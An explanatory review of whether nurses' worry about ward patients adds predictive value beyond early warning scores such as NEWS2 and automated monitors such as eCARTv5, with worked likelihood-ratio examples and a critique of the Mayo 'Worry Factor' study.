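# What nurses' worry adds to automated monitoring of deteriorating hospital patients

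## How hospitals watch for deteriorating patients, and how a warning is judged

Some patients get suddenly worse after they are admitted to hospital, for example because an infection spreads, a clot lodges in a lung or a surgical wound starts to bleed out of sight. Clinicians call this clinical deterioration, an acute worsening that raises a patient's short-term risk of death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Kotula, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it happens to as many as 5% of people in hospital. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) found it in 4.6% of 362,926 admissions on the ordinary wards of one American hospital group, counting only deaths on the ward and transfers from there straight to intensive care.

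Hospitals identify deteriorating patients in two ways. Staff or software turn measurements into a score and respond when it gets high, or a person, usually a nurse but sometimes a relative or the patient, notices that something is wrong and speaks up. The two methods often agree. The difficult cases are those in which the score is reassuring but the nurse is still worried.

### Between rounds

A patient in intensive care usually has a continuous monitor and a dedicated nurse. On a general ward in Britain, one nurse often looks after six to ten patients (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025, *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*). Most of these patients have no continuous monitor. Instead, a nurse or healthcare assistant comes round to take and record their vital signs (breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and a check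 on alertness).

A patient's last set of vital signs determines how soon the next is due. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the British guidance, a patient whose signs are all normal needs a new set only every 12 hours. Mildly abnormal signs call for one every four to six hours, and worse signs for one every hour or more often. So a patient whose signs were normal at eight in the morning, and whose bowel perforates at nine, could have no scheduled measurement until eight in the evening. Wards mostly measure more often than that. *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*, an audit of 36 Australian wards, found at least one vital sign recorded every eight hours in 91.6% of 10,383 checks, and a complete set in 83.1%.

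Ward staff also measure breathing rate inaccurately, although it is one of the signs most closely tied to deterioration, as *Initiatives to detect and prevent death from perioperative deterioration* points out. In the four hours before a cardiorespiratory arrest, 59.4% of patients have at least one abnormal vital sign, according to the trial protocol *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, which leaves about four in ten with none. Nurses see each patient many more times than they take measurements, because they also come in to give medicines and help people wash.

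When something looks wrong, a nurse can call the ward doctor or, in many hospitals, a rapid response team of critical care staff who come to the patient's bedside. Some hospitals call it a medical emergency team. British hospitals often have critical care outreach, which nurses may run on their own. According to *Emergency critical care*, the teams usually include critical care doctors and nurses, with physiotherapists or respiratory therapists. It also cites a Portuguese study in which the team stayed a median of 35 minutes. Of the 23 studies in *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?*, 15 described round-the-clock cover.

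Hospitals that have a rapid response team do not always call it. In the Australian audit, staff made a rapid response call in only 26.8% of the checks where the patient's signs had met a trigger, though that figure includes milder triggers below the threshold for calling the full team.

Delays in reaching critical care seem to increase deaths, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect. In *Increased time from physiological derangement to critical care admission associates with mortality*, Whebell, Prower and colleagues (2021) looked back at 632 ward patients at a London hospital trust whose early warning score had reached the emergency level and stayed high until they went to critical care. The median wait was 6.3 hours, and 16.3% of the patients died in critical care. After adjustment for age, frailty and severity of illness, each extra hour was associated with 2% higher odds of death,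 or about 22% over ten hours. The confidence interval for the hourly odds ratio ran from 1.0 to 1.04, so the true effect could be close to zero. The study also left out patients who recovered on the ward or died before reaching critical care.

### Adding up a score

An early warning score is a sum that a nurse can do on paper. Morgan and colleagues introduced a chart for it in 1997, according to *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, and hospitals went on to use many variants, including the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). Britain settled on one national version, NEWS, in 2012. The Royal College of Physicians published the current revision, NEWS2, in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). NEWS2 assigns points as follows.

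| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Blood oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | no | | yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
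| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |
| Alertness | alert | | | newly confused, or not fully awake |

(A second oxygen scale exists for patients with a type of chronic respiratory failure.)

An invented patient, a woman of 71, had bowel surgery two days ago. At 6 pm she is breathing 21 times a minute (2 points), her oxygen saturation is 95% on ordinary air (1) and her pulse is 96 (1). Her systolic pressure of 112, temperature of 37.8 and alertness each score 0, so her total is 4. A registered nurse must assess her and decide whether to do more, and her next set of vital signs is due within four to six hours.

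At 10 pm she is breathing 24 times a minute (2), and her saturation is still 95% (1), but only because she is now on extra oxygen (2). Her blood pressure is 104 (1), her pulse 112 (2) and her temperature 38.3 (1). The total is 9. A total of 5 requires an urgent review by a clinician competent in acute illness, and a total of 7 requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. She passed both thresholds between one round and the next. A score of 3 on any one measurement also requires an urgent review.

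If her blood pressure at 6 pm had been 110 instead of 112, she would have scored 5 and her checks would have become hourly. The scoring bands are also the same for every patient, so if her usual pressure is 160, a steep fall to 112 still adds no points. The opposite error is common too. A patient whose breathing is always fast can score high for days without any new decline. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why NEWS2 produces so many false positives.

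### Calling because of worry

Suppose that at 6 pm the nurse also noticed that this patient had gone quiet, that her hands were clammy and that she had left her tea. None of these observations would add points to her early warning score. A worry criterion is a rule that lets the nurse call the rapid response team whatever the vital signs show. Such criteria are as old as the teams. Those that Liverpool Hospital in Sydney drew up in 1990 already covered any patient about whom staff were seriously worried. The hospital in *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* lists "worried" staff as a trigger, along with a pulse above 130 and a MEWS above 6, and its team aims to arrive within five minutes.

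Worry is harder to define than a pulse of 130. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) defines it as clinical reasoning combined with intuition that comes before the deterioration. This definition is hard to apply because nobody at the bedside can know yet whether the patient will deteriorate. In practice, nurses decide for themselves whether they are worried enough to call for help.

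In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians wants any concern to prompt an urgent review, and says that concern "should always override the NEWS" when a professional thinks care needs to escalate. The override can only escalate care, so a worried nurse can call for help when a patient scores 1, but the guidance doesn't let a nurse ignore a 7 because they aren't worried.

### Software that rescores the record

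Once vital signs are in an electronic record, a computer can add up an early warning score or do a more complex calculation. An automated monitor is software that scores patients continuously from the record and displays or sends an alert. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one well-documented example, which was trained on 901,491 admissions. eCARTv5 uses 97 inputs, compared with seven for NEWS2. Its inputs are vital signs, blood tests, age, time of day, nurses' routine entries such as the oxygen a patient is getting, and trends. The training method, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting score, from 0 to 100, ranks the patient's risk of death or intensive care transfer over the next 24 hours. The investigators treated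 a score of 93 as moderate risk and 97 as high.

Unlike the paper chart, such a monitor uses recent history and recalculates whenever new data arrive. The highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours are among its most heavily weighted inputs, so our patient's fall in pressure could count even while each reading stayed within a normal band. When Churpek and colleagues ran the monitor live, it recalculated a median of 74 times per stay. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary alternative built into a widely used record system, recalculates every 15 minutes, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*.

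Frequent recalculation can add less than it seems to, though. If a nurse takes vital signs every four hours, a score that refreshes every 15 minutes is calculated 16 times from the same set of signs, with perhaps a new blood result in between. Some inputs also depend on someone already suspecting that the patient is deteriorating. Doctors tend to order lactate and blood gas tests only for patients who are getting worse, as Churpek and colleagues acknowledge.

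Rapid response nurses received the alerts on mobile devices at four of the seven hospital sites that Edelson and colleagues studied.

### Why most alerts are false

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patient-shifts, each covering one patient over one nursing shift, 10 include a deterioration. The warning score in this example has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the other patients unflagged.

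| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alert | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do deteriorate, which here is 8 out of 107, or 7.5%. More than nine alerts in ten are false because deterioration is rare. The score flags four fifths of the 10 patient-shifts with deterioration and only one tenth of the 990 without, but that tenth produces 99 false alerts. In a unit where 100 of every 1,000 patient-shifts involve deterioration, the same score would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, a predictive value of 47%.

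The likelihood ratio measures how strong a signal is, regardless of how common the problem is. It is the factor by which the signal multiplies the odds of deterioration. For an alert, it equals sensitivity divided by the false alert rate, here 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. The alert therefore raises the odds from 10 to 990 to 80 to 990, which is the same 7.5%. For half of the alerts on this ward to be true, a score would need a likelihood ratio of 99, which at 80% sensitivity requires a specificity of about 99.2%.

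Real scores perform much like the invented one. In Edelson and colleagues' data, a NEWS of 5 or more had a per-reading sensitivity of 51.5%, specificity of 94.5% and positive predictive value of 9.5%, which implies that about 1.1% of readings came within a day before a deterioration. Per admission, 84.2% of the patients who deteriorated had reached 5 at some point beforehand, but so had 31.8% of all patients. A hospital can therefore describe the same score as catching half of its deteriorations or most of them, depending on whether it counts readings or admissions.

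Published studies tend to emphasize another figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a score ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it always compares one patient of each kind, it does not reflect how rare deterioration is. Even with a high AUROC of 0.87, about 129 of the 990 uneventful patient-shifts on the ward above would, on average, score higher than a shift with a deterioration. Kotula and colleagues had a model with that AUROC, and when they set it to flag the riskiest 5% of observations, seven in eight alerts were false.

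AUROC can hide improvements as well. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, eCARTv5 scored 0.895 against 0.829 for NEWS, which looks like a small step. At nearly the same sensitivity it cut the false alerts from about 9.5 per true one to under 5. (The paper lists AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, among its authors' affiliations.)

An alert can be counted as false because the treatment it prompted worked. Suppose the outreach team comes to our patient at 10 pm, starts antibiotics and fluids, and she recovers on the ward. A study that counts only intensive care admission and death would record her alert as a false positive. Any study of a warning that people act on has this problem, which makes good warnings look worse than they are.

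### What concern would have to add

Likelihood ratios can also show whether a nurse's worry adds information to the score. Suppose worry has a likelihood ratio of 4, whatever the score. Among the 107 flagged patients, it would raise the chance of deterioration from 7.5% to about 24%, which would help greatly in deciding whom to see first. Among the 893 unflagged patients, it would raise the chance from 0.2% to 0.9%, roughly the ward's average risk. So a criterion that summons a team to patients with low scores because a nurse is worried needs either a much higher likelihood ratio or a response that uses few resources, unless one thinks finding the rare deteriorating patient is worth many wasted visits. If the nurse is worried only because she has just read a score of 7 on the chart, her worry adds no information.

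Even if nurses' concern helps predict which patients will deteriorate, acting on it may not help those patients, because the warning can come too late or reach a team that has nothing to offer.

For the first question, interviews and case reviews can show what nurses notice before a patient's measurements change, and ward studies in which nurses record their worry in advance can estimate its likelihood ratio. Tests of algorithms at hospitals that did not build them show how much other people could add to a monitor, and experiments on patient records can show how much of a monitor's accuracy comes from clinicians' own suspicions. For the second question, there are records of calls that staff made on worry alone, trials and before-and-after comparisons of deployed systems, and studies of how constant alarms affect the staff who must answer them.

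Many of these studies define deterioration in a way that can exaggerate how well worry predicts it. *Indicators of clinical deterioration in adult general ward patients from nurses’ perspectives* (Chung and Jung, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of the signs nurses use, and 13 of them defined deterioration as the activation of a warning system, such as a call to a rapid response team. Where worry is a permitted reason to call, that definition is close to circular, because a call made out of worry is itself counted as the deterioration that the worry predicted.

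## Interviews, case reviews and theory: what nurses notice before the numbers change

Nurses who look back on a patient's decline often describe signs that a vital signs chart doesn't record, such as a grey face or a talkative man who had stopped talking. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues gathered these descriptions in a systematic review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015). They searched four databases up to February 2014 for studies of nurses' worry about adults on general wards. They kept 18 studies, eight of them Australian, from 4,006 records, reference lists and experts' suggestions. Thirteen used interviews and other qualitative methods, and the other five analysed calls that staff had made to rapid response teams out of worry.

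The studies used 170 terms for what had worried nurses. Douw and colleagues merged the synonyms into 37 signs and sorted those into ten indicators.

| Indicator | What nurses described | Studies (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | noisy, cannot finish a sentence, needs more oxygen to keep the same saturation | 9 |
| Circulation | paler or greyer than usual, clammy, cold feet | 9 |
| Temperature | shivering fits, fever, low temperature | 3 |
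| Mental state | vaguer, slower, sleepy, confused | 9 |
| Agitation | cannot get comfortable, pulls at tubes, presses the buzzer more often | 10 |
| Pain | new or increasing, for example in the chest or jaw | 8 |
| Unexpected course | not recovering as expected, not eating, swollen abdomen | 7 |
| Patient feels unwell | feels "not right", has a sense of impending doom | 2 |
| Nurse's impression | not the patient's normal face, quieter, a look in the eyes | 11 |
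| Knowing without a reason | gut feeling, "cannot put a finger on it" | 11 |

Gut feeling and the impression that a patient looks wrong each appear in 11 of the 13 qualitative studies and in none of the five analyses of calls. A nurse who phones a team has to give a reason, and she will probably say "breathless" even if she went to the bedside because of how the patient's face looked. Interviewers who ask about intuition encourage nurses to talk about it. Neither method reliably measures how often each cue matters.

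Seven of the 18 studies reported worry before vital signs had worsened. Douw and colleagues also cite seven studies for worry over minor changes in vital signs, and these may well be the same ones. If so, "before the numbers change" often means before they change enough to trigger a call. The list of cues includes a breathing rate "just more than the day before".

The criteria for triggering a call also differed from today's scores. Twelve of the studies described a response system, and in seven of those, all Australian, a vital sign triggered a call only if it crossed a limit on its own. A patient with several mildly abnormal signs could stay within every limit. NEWS2 would flag many such patients, and it also scores new confusion, which is on the nurses' list. So in some cases where nurses worried before an older system triggered a call, the patient would now already have a high score.

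### What worry consists of

In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) tried to define "worry" through a concept analysis, a method for working out what a word means from how the literature uses it. They sorted the content of 22 articles into what comes before worry, what it consists of and what follows from it.

Worry has been described as four overlapping activities. A nurse assesses the patient, by feeling for a pulse or listening to the breathing as well as by reading the monitor. She senses that something is off. She recognises that the patient isn't following the course she expected, and she interprets all this in light of her experience, sometimes without being aware of it. Nurses first need what they call knowing the patient, a picture of how this person normally looks and behaves. An agency nurse on her first shift doesn't have that picture, so she can't notice that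 a usually boisterous patient has turned sombre.

Knowing the patient can also mislead a nurse. *The role of the ward nurse in recognition and response* (Donnelly, Fry and colleagues, 2024) summarises interviews in which 30 experienced Australian nurses explained how they detect deterioration. The summary includes both knowing the patient and "normalising the abnormal". A nurse used to a patient's fast breathing may discount a high respiratory rate, rightly or wrongly.

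Whether nurses act on their worry depends on the ward. Byrne and colleagues contrast nurses who act on it with nurses who fear being wrong and wait, though they admit that this two-way split is too simple. A measure based on nurses' calls about worry therefore reflects the ward's culture as well as the patient's condition.

The concept analysis adds less independent evidence than its date suggests because it draws repeatedly on Douw's work and on Cioffi's interviews with Australian nurses, which the 2015 review had already covered. It does not grade the quality of the articles it uses. It calls worry a "sensitive indicator" of deterioration, but a concept analysis cannot establish how many deteriorating patients worry flags. Donnelly and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of ward nurses' part in recognising and responding to deterioration and found no randomised or quasi-randomised experiments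 among them.

### Why a hunch could be right

The best-known theory of nurses' intuition comes from Patricia Benner, an American nursing scholar, who adapted a general model of how people acquire skills. In it, a nurse passes through five stages, from a novice who follows rules regardless of context to an expert who sees what is wrong and what to do about it without working through steps. For *From beginner to expert* (1992), she and her colleagues collected stories from 105 intensive care nurses in eight hospitals through group interviews and watched some of the nurses at work. They concluded that nurses at different levels notice different things in the same kind of situation.

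A chapter that draws on Benner's work, in the nursing handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2008), explains how this might happen. Experience with similar patients teaches a nurse how a recovery should go, and she notices when a patient's recovery is different. She can detect some differences only by touch, sound or sight, such as a difference in how the skin feels. The chapter also warns that faulty memory can distort these impressions, and that nurses should investigate them rather than treat them as conclusions.

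Gobet and Chassy, in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, accept that the intuition is real but doubt Benner's stages of expertise. Her group assigned nurses to stages by years of experience and supervisors' opinions, and neither is a reliable sign of skill. AHRQ's handbook also calls years of experience an inadequate predictor of expertise.

Their alternative comes from research on chess. Experts have the same limits on attention and short-term memory as everyone else, but through practice they have stored many patterns in long-term memory. Some patterns grow into templates, which have a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. A nurse's template for "second day after bowel surgery" might have slots for colour, appetite and pain. When what she sees matches a stored pattern, she thinks of an action or another place to look. She is conscious only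 of the result, which would explain why a nurse can be sure that something is wrong but unable to say what. Gobet and colleagues have simulated parts of this process on computers for chess, but the application to nursing is an argument by analogy.

Pattern recognition explains how a hunch could be right, but people can learn misleading patterns just as easily. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein, who had studied skilled fire commanders, asked when to trust a hunch. They agreed that intuition becomes skilled only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

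Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. The researchers asked them about particular incidents in detail and identified a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which were then used in a training programme.

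### Does a general ward meet the conditions?

Deterioration does have some regular signs. When a patient bleeds, blood vessels in the skin narrow to maintain blood pressure, so the hands can turn cold and clammy while the pressure is still normal. Douw and colleagues cite a study by Jacques and colleagues (2006) that linked poor circulation in the limbs to death and cardiac arrest, and an altered mental state to death, cardiac arrest and intensive care admission. Other events, such as a sudden abnormal heart rhythm, may give no visible warning. Ward nurses may also care for eight patients with eight different illnesses, while neonatal nurses see one kind of patient and watch for a few familiar dangers.

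The feedback condition is less well met. On the hypothetical ward with 10 deteriorations in every 1,000 patient-shifts, a nurse who looks after eight patients on each of her 200 shifts a year would be on duty for about 16 deteriorations. That gives her few cases to learn from, and she would often not find out whether her judgement had been right.

Suppose the nurse worries about the bowel surgery patient at 6 pm, a doctor finds nothing, and her shift ends at 8. The patient passes both NEWS2 thresholds by 10 pm, but unless someone tells the nurse the next day, she may remember the episode as a false alarm. If a team had come at 6 pm and given antibiotics, and the patient had recovered, she couldn't know whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Her misses are the hardest to learn from, because when a patient who seemed fine to her collapses at midnight, the night staff find out and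 she may not.

A nurse quickly learns whether the doctor minded being called. Byrne and colleagues describe nurses who hold back because they feel their coworkers undervalue their assessments. Such feedback can make nurses less likely to raise concerns without making their assessments more accurate.

Some of the feedback is also misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for a setting that teaches wrong intuitions. Their example is a physician who had a gift for predicting which of his patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. A worried nurse does nothing so harmful, but she checks the patient more often, so she will find more abnormal readings than she would in a patient she wasn't worried about, and each one will seem to prove her right.

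Nurses come across less well in simulations than in interviews. *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration?* (Massey, Chaboyer and Anderson, 2016) describes a test of 35 nurses at a rural Australian hospital, whose scores for knowledge and management of deterioration ranged from 27% to 91%. The signs they most often failed to assess properly were breathing rate and capillary refill, which is how fast colour returns to the skin after someone presses on it. Capillary refill is one of the bedside cues that nurses could add to a warning score, which doesn't include it. In a later study of 44 nurses, the younger ones scored higher on knowledge and awareness of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with theories that intuition grows with years of service. Neither study is quite a fair test of worry, though, because nurses have never met a simulated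 patient before and can't know what is normal for them.

Kahneman and Klein would expect this unevenness. They use the term "fractionated expertise" when people in a profession are skilled at some of its tasks but have little skill at others. Nurses appear on both of two older lists, one of professions in which researchers had found expertise and one of professions in which experienced people did poorly. A ward nurse may well be good at recognising sepsis after bowel surgery but no better than chance at recognising a condition she has seen only twice.

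### Three sources of added value

Concern could improve on a warning score in three ways, and each would call for a different change to the monitor.

Colour, clammy skin, restlessness and an abandoned cup of tea may appear in a free-text note, but a model that reads only structured data cannot recover them. Douw and colleagues class four of the ten indicators as unrelated to vital signs: agitation, pain, an unexpected course and the patient's own sense of being unwell. These four are the most likely to provide information that the monitor lacks altogether. A hospital could capture some of it by asking nurses to enter the signs, or their worry itself, as structured data.

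**Cues that a nurse sees before anyone charts them.** Breathing rate is on every chart, but a nurse who brings medicines at 8 pm can see that a patient is breathing fast two hours before the next round. Her advantage here is one of time, and it shrinks as measurements become more frequent. It can also disappear from the records. If she takes an early set of vital signs because she is worried, and the score comes out at 7, the score will get the credit for the detection. (Her extra checks are themselves a trace of worry, and some models are built to read it.)

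A nurse can weigh charted data better than a crude score does, for example by noticing a steep fall in blood pressure that the NEWS2 bands miss. In the long run, though, the evidence favours statistical rules over human judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between human judgement and statistical or mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, people did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, since people given the same facts twice often reach different conclusions. In one study, a statistical model of each clinician's own judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician. A nurse's weighing of the chart therefore adds less to a monitor such as eCARTv5, which already takes account of trends, than to a paper score.

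These sources partly overlap. If only the patient's daughter knows her usual blood pressure and mentions it at visiting time, the nurse weighs the reading better because of a fact that isn't in the chart. Still, the theory suggests that nurses' concern keeps its advantage longest when it draws on information that never enters the record.

### What hindsight and selected cases hide

Most studies in these reviews began with a deterioration or a call for help and worked backwards. Several of the studies that Massey and colleagues reviewed recruited nurses because they had cared for a deteriorating patient. This is a sensible way to find out what nurses notice, but it leaves out patients who worried a nurse and then went home well.

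The omission matters a great deal. Suppose researchers interview the nurses on the hypothetical ward about its 10 deteriorations and learn that they were worried in 7. If the nurses had also worried in 20 of the 990 uneventful patient-shifts, worry has a likelihood ratio of about 35, and a worried nurse is right about one time in four. If they had worried in 400 of those shifts, the ratio is about 1.7, and a worried nurse is right less than one time in fifty. The interviews would be identical in both cases. Gobet and Chassy make the same criticism of Benner's methods, which cannot show how often nurses' intuitions are wrong.

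Even the figure of 7 in 10 would be doubtful. A nurse who knows that her patient collapsed may remember a vague unease as a clear warning, and a nurse who felt no worry has little reason to volunteer for an interview. Analyses of calls don't rely on memory, but they include only the worry that someone voiced.

Researchers also have trouble establishing from case reviews whether a nurse's worry came before the patient's vital signs changed. If a nurse became worried at 6 pm and the next set of vital signs, at 10 pm, was abnormal, the worry seems to have come four hours before the change, but the patient's breathing may already have been fast at 6 pm without anyone counting it. So a retrospective study usually can't show whether the nurse noticed something the chart has no place for or a change in a vital sign that nobody had measured yet.

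Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision. The 37 signs are the ones nurses believe they respond to, and the cues they actually respond to may be partly different. Douw and colleagues knew that almost all their evidence was retrospective and asked for a prospective study in which nurses would systematically record their worry and its signs.

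## Ward studies that scored nurses' worry in advance

Douw and colleagues called for a prospective study in their 2015 review and published one a year later. In it, nurses on three Dutch surgical wards scored their patients before anyone knew the outcome. In 2019 a group at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota published a study that also covered medical wards and recorded worry as a single number.

### The Worry Factor

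Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, developed their 0-to-4 scale in ten focus groups with about 150 ward staff. Nurses give a 0 or 1 if they don't believe the patient is deteriorating, and a 2, 3 or 4 if they do, with higher scores for greater worry or certainty.

Nurses on four units with 100 beds in all scored each patient on a form at the start of every eight-hour shift, and again whenever their view changed. The scores did not go into the medical record. The researchers collected about 93% of the expected forms, which covered 31,159 patient-shifts and 3,185 patients.

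Nurses gave about three quarters of patients a score of 0 at the start of a shift. Across the whole study, they gave only 82 scores of 3 or 4 at that point, but they raised a score to 3 or 4 another 405 times during shifts. Most cases of strong worry arose during shifts, so a form completed once per shift would have missed them.

The researchers counted 492 potential deteriorations, in which a nurse gave a 3 or 4, or gave a 2 and asked a clinician to come to the bedside. Three reviewers then read each patient's record: a doctor from the same specialty, an experienced nurse, and a third clinician who knew the project. None of them had cared for the patient or knew the nurse's score. They judged whether the patient had been deteriorating significantly at the time and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. By majority vote they confirmed 380 of the 492, or 77%. Nurse and doctor reviewers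 dissented about equally often, though the researchers had expected the nurses to side with the worried nurse more.

The whole study recorded only 169 rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and resuscitations, so staff probably managed many of the 380 confirmed deteriorations on the ward. A study that counted only transfers and deaths would have classed those cases as false alarms.

The 77% is a positive predictive value, though, so it doesn't measure how many deteriorations the nurses missed. The reviewers looked only at patients whom a nurse had flagged. If 1% of the other 30,667 patient-shifts had also included a deterioration, the nurses would have missed about 307 cases, and their sensitivity would have been 55%. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that they could have overlooked patients whom the nurse missed and who recovered without a call or a transfer.

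For intensive care transfer within 24 hours, a score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8, and a score of 4 had one of 40.4. By comparison, a NEWS of 5 or more had a ratio of about 9, calculated from the sensitivity and specificity that Edelson and colleagues measured. The AUROC for worry was 0.964 with all five levels and 0.920 when 0 was merged with 1 and 3 with 4. A yes-or-no worry criterion therefore loses some of the information in the score, perhaps including the difference between a patient who is fine and one who is fine but worth watching.

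Both figures are higher than the 0.895 for eCARTv5, the best of the six scores that Edelson and colleagues compared. Romero-Brufau and colleagues take worry's advantage over published early warning scores as a sign that nurses use more than vital signs, but the comparison doesn't establish this because it involves different patients, outcomes and ways of counting. They didn't run a warning score on their own patients. They also don't report how long before the transfer the worry began, so a nurse who wrote down a 4 for a patient already gasping, 20 minutes before he left for intensive care, would count as having predicted the transfer.

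### Figures that do not agree

Romero-Brufau and colleagues give the baseline risk of intensive care transfer as 0.15% per patient-day. At three shifts a day, the study's 31,159 patient-shifts make about 10,400 patient-days, so that rate would mean about 16 transfers. They counted 76, or 0.73% per patient-day. Even dividing by every day of every hospital stay would give a rate of about 0.4%.

The error matters because the paper's most sobering result seems to depend on it. After a score of 3 or 4, the reported risk of transfer was 2.6% per patient-day, so about 97 in 100 patients with a very worried nurse would not go to intensive care the next day. Applying the likelihood ratio of 17.8 to a baseline of 0.15% gives this 2.6%, but applying it to a baseline of 0.73% gives nearly 12%, or about one patient in nine. If the researchers instead counted the 2.6% directly, the likelihood ratio is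 wrong and should be under 4. The high AUROC fits the larger ratio better, but the published figures aren't enough to determine which number is wrong.

The numbers for rapid response calls are also hard to reconcile. A call reportedly followed 37% of rises to 3 or 4 within 24 hours, or about 150 of 405 rises, yet the study counted only 86 calls. This is possible because several rises in one patient can precede the same call. For rises to 2 or more, the reported 16% is about 229 rises, so even if worry preceded every call, each call would have to follow between two and three rises on average. The paper also lists 213 patients with outcome events but counts only 169 events.

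In the results of Romero-Brufau and colleagues, the ratio for needing intensive care is 17.8 for patients with a score of 3 or more. Their discussion says these patients are 40 times more likely to need it, but the ratio of 40.4 is for a score of 4 alone, which nurses gave in only 92 of the 1,430 rises. The absolute risks are uncertain.

### Worry that causes what it predicts

The nurses in the Mayo study rightly acted on their worry, which could therefore lead to the outcome it was supposed to predict. They phoned a clinician in 93% of cases when a score rose to 2 and in 98% when it rose to 4. The clinician came to the bedside in 29% of cases after a rise to 2, 38% after a rise to 3 and 43% after a rise to 4.

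Intensive care transfer is a less circular outcome than a rapid response call, because someone other than the nurse has to agree to it, but worry also affects transfers. If nurses gave a score of 3 to 100 patients at random, they would phone about 97 times, and clinicians would visit 38 of the patients. If those clinicians sent two extra patients to intensive care as a precaution, the transfer rate would be about 2.7%, against a baseline of 0.7%. The score would then have a likelihood ratio of nearly 4, even though nurses had assigned it at random.

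This also gives a rough limit on how much of the result could be self-fulfilling. For random scores to produce a ratio of 17.8, clinicians would have to send about 11 of the 38 patients they visited to intensive care, even though those patients were no sicker than anyone else on the ward. That is hard to believe, so most of a ratio that large would have to come from real differences between patients. A ratio under 4 could more plausibly be self-fulfilling.

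A nurse's worry can also change when a patient goes to intensive care. A patient who would have gone 30 hours after the nurse became worried may go after ten because she phoned for help, which turns a false alarm into a correct prediction under the 24-hour rule. Successful treatment has the opposite effect, because a patient who recovers on the ward counts as a false alarm. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

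The blinded reviews help because they don't depend on a transfer, but the nurses' worry had already affected the records the reviewers read. If a doctor came because a nurse phoned, the record may include the doctor's note and blood tests, and a reviewer may well judge the patient sicker than he would from routine entries alone.

Researchers can't ethically ask nurses to record their worry without acting on it. They can use outcomes that a nurse's call is less likely to cause, such as cardiac arrest, but the Mayo study had only seven resuscitations.

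### Experience, and whether two nurses agree

Reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations flagged by nurses with less than a year of experience and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses (P = 0.04). This fits the idea that ward nurses learn to recognise deterioration, at least early in their careers. It only weakly supports the stronger claim that intuition keeps growing over decades, because the test compares first-year nurses with everyone else.

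The gap in confirmation rates, 68% for newer nurses and 79% for veterans, may not reflect skill. The percentages imply that the newer nurses raised roughly 55 to 100 of the 492 flags, although they completed only 7% of the forms. They seem to have flagged patients more readily than their colleagues did, which usually means being wrong more often. A new nurse who flags readily could therefore have a lower confirmation rate than a veteran and still miss fewer deteriorating patients.

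To test agreement, charge nurses, who run a unit during a shift, independently scored some of the same patients. In 611 patient-shifts, the two nurses gave the same score 70% of the time and agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time. The 93% is not reassuring, because nearly every patient is scored 0 or 1 and nurses would often agree by chance. If both assigned scores at random, in the proportions that nurses used at the start of shifts, they would give the same score 63% of the time and agree on deterioration 96% of the time.

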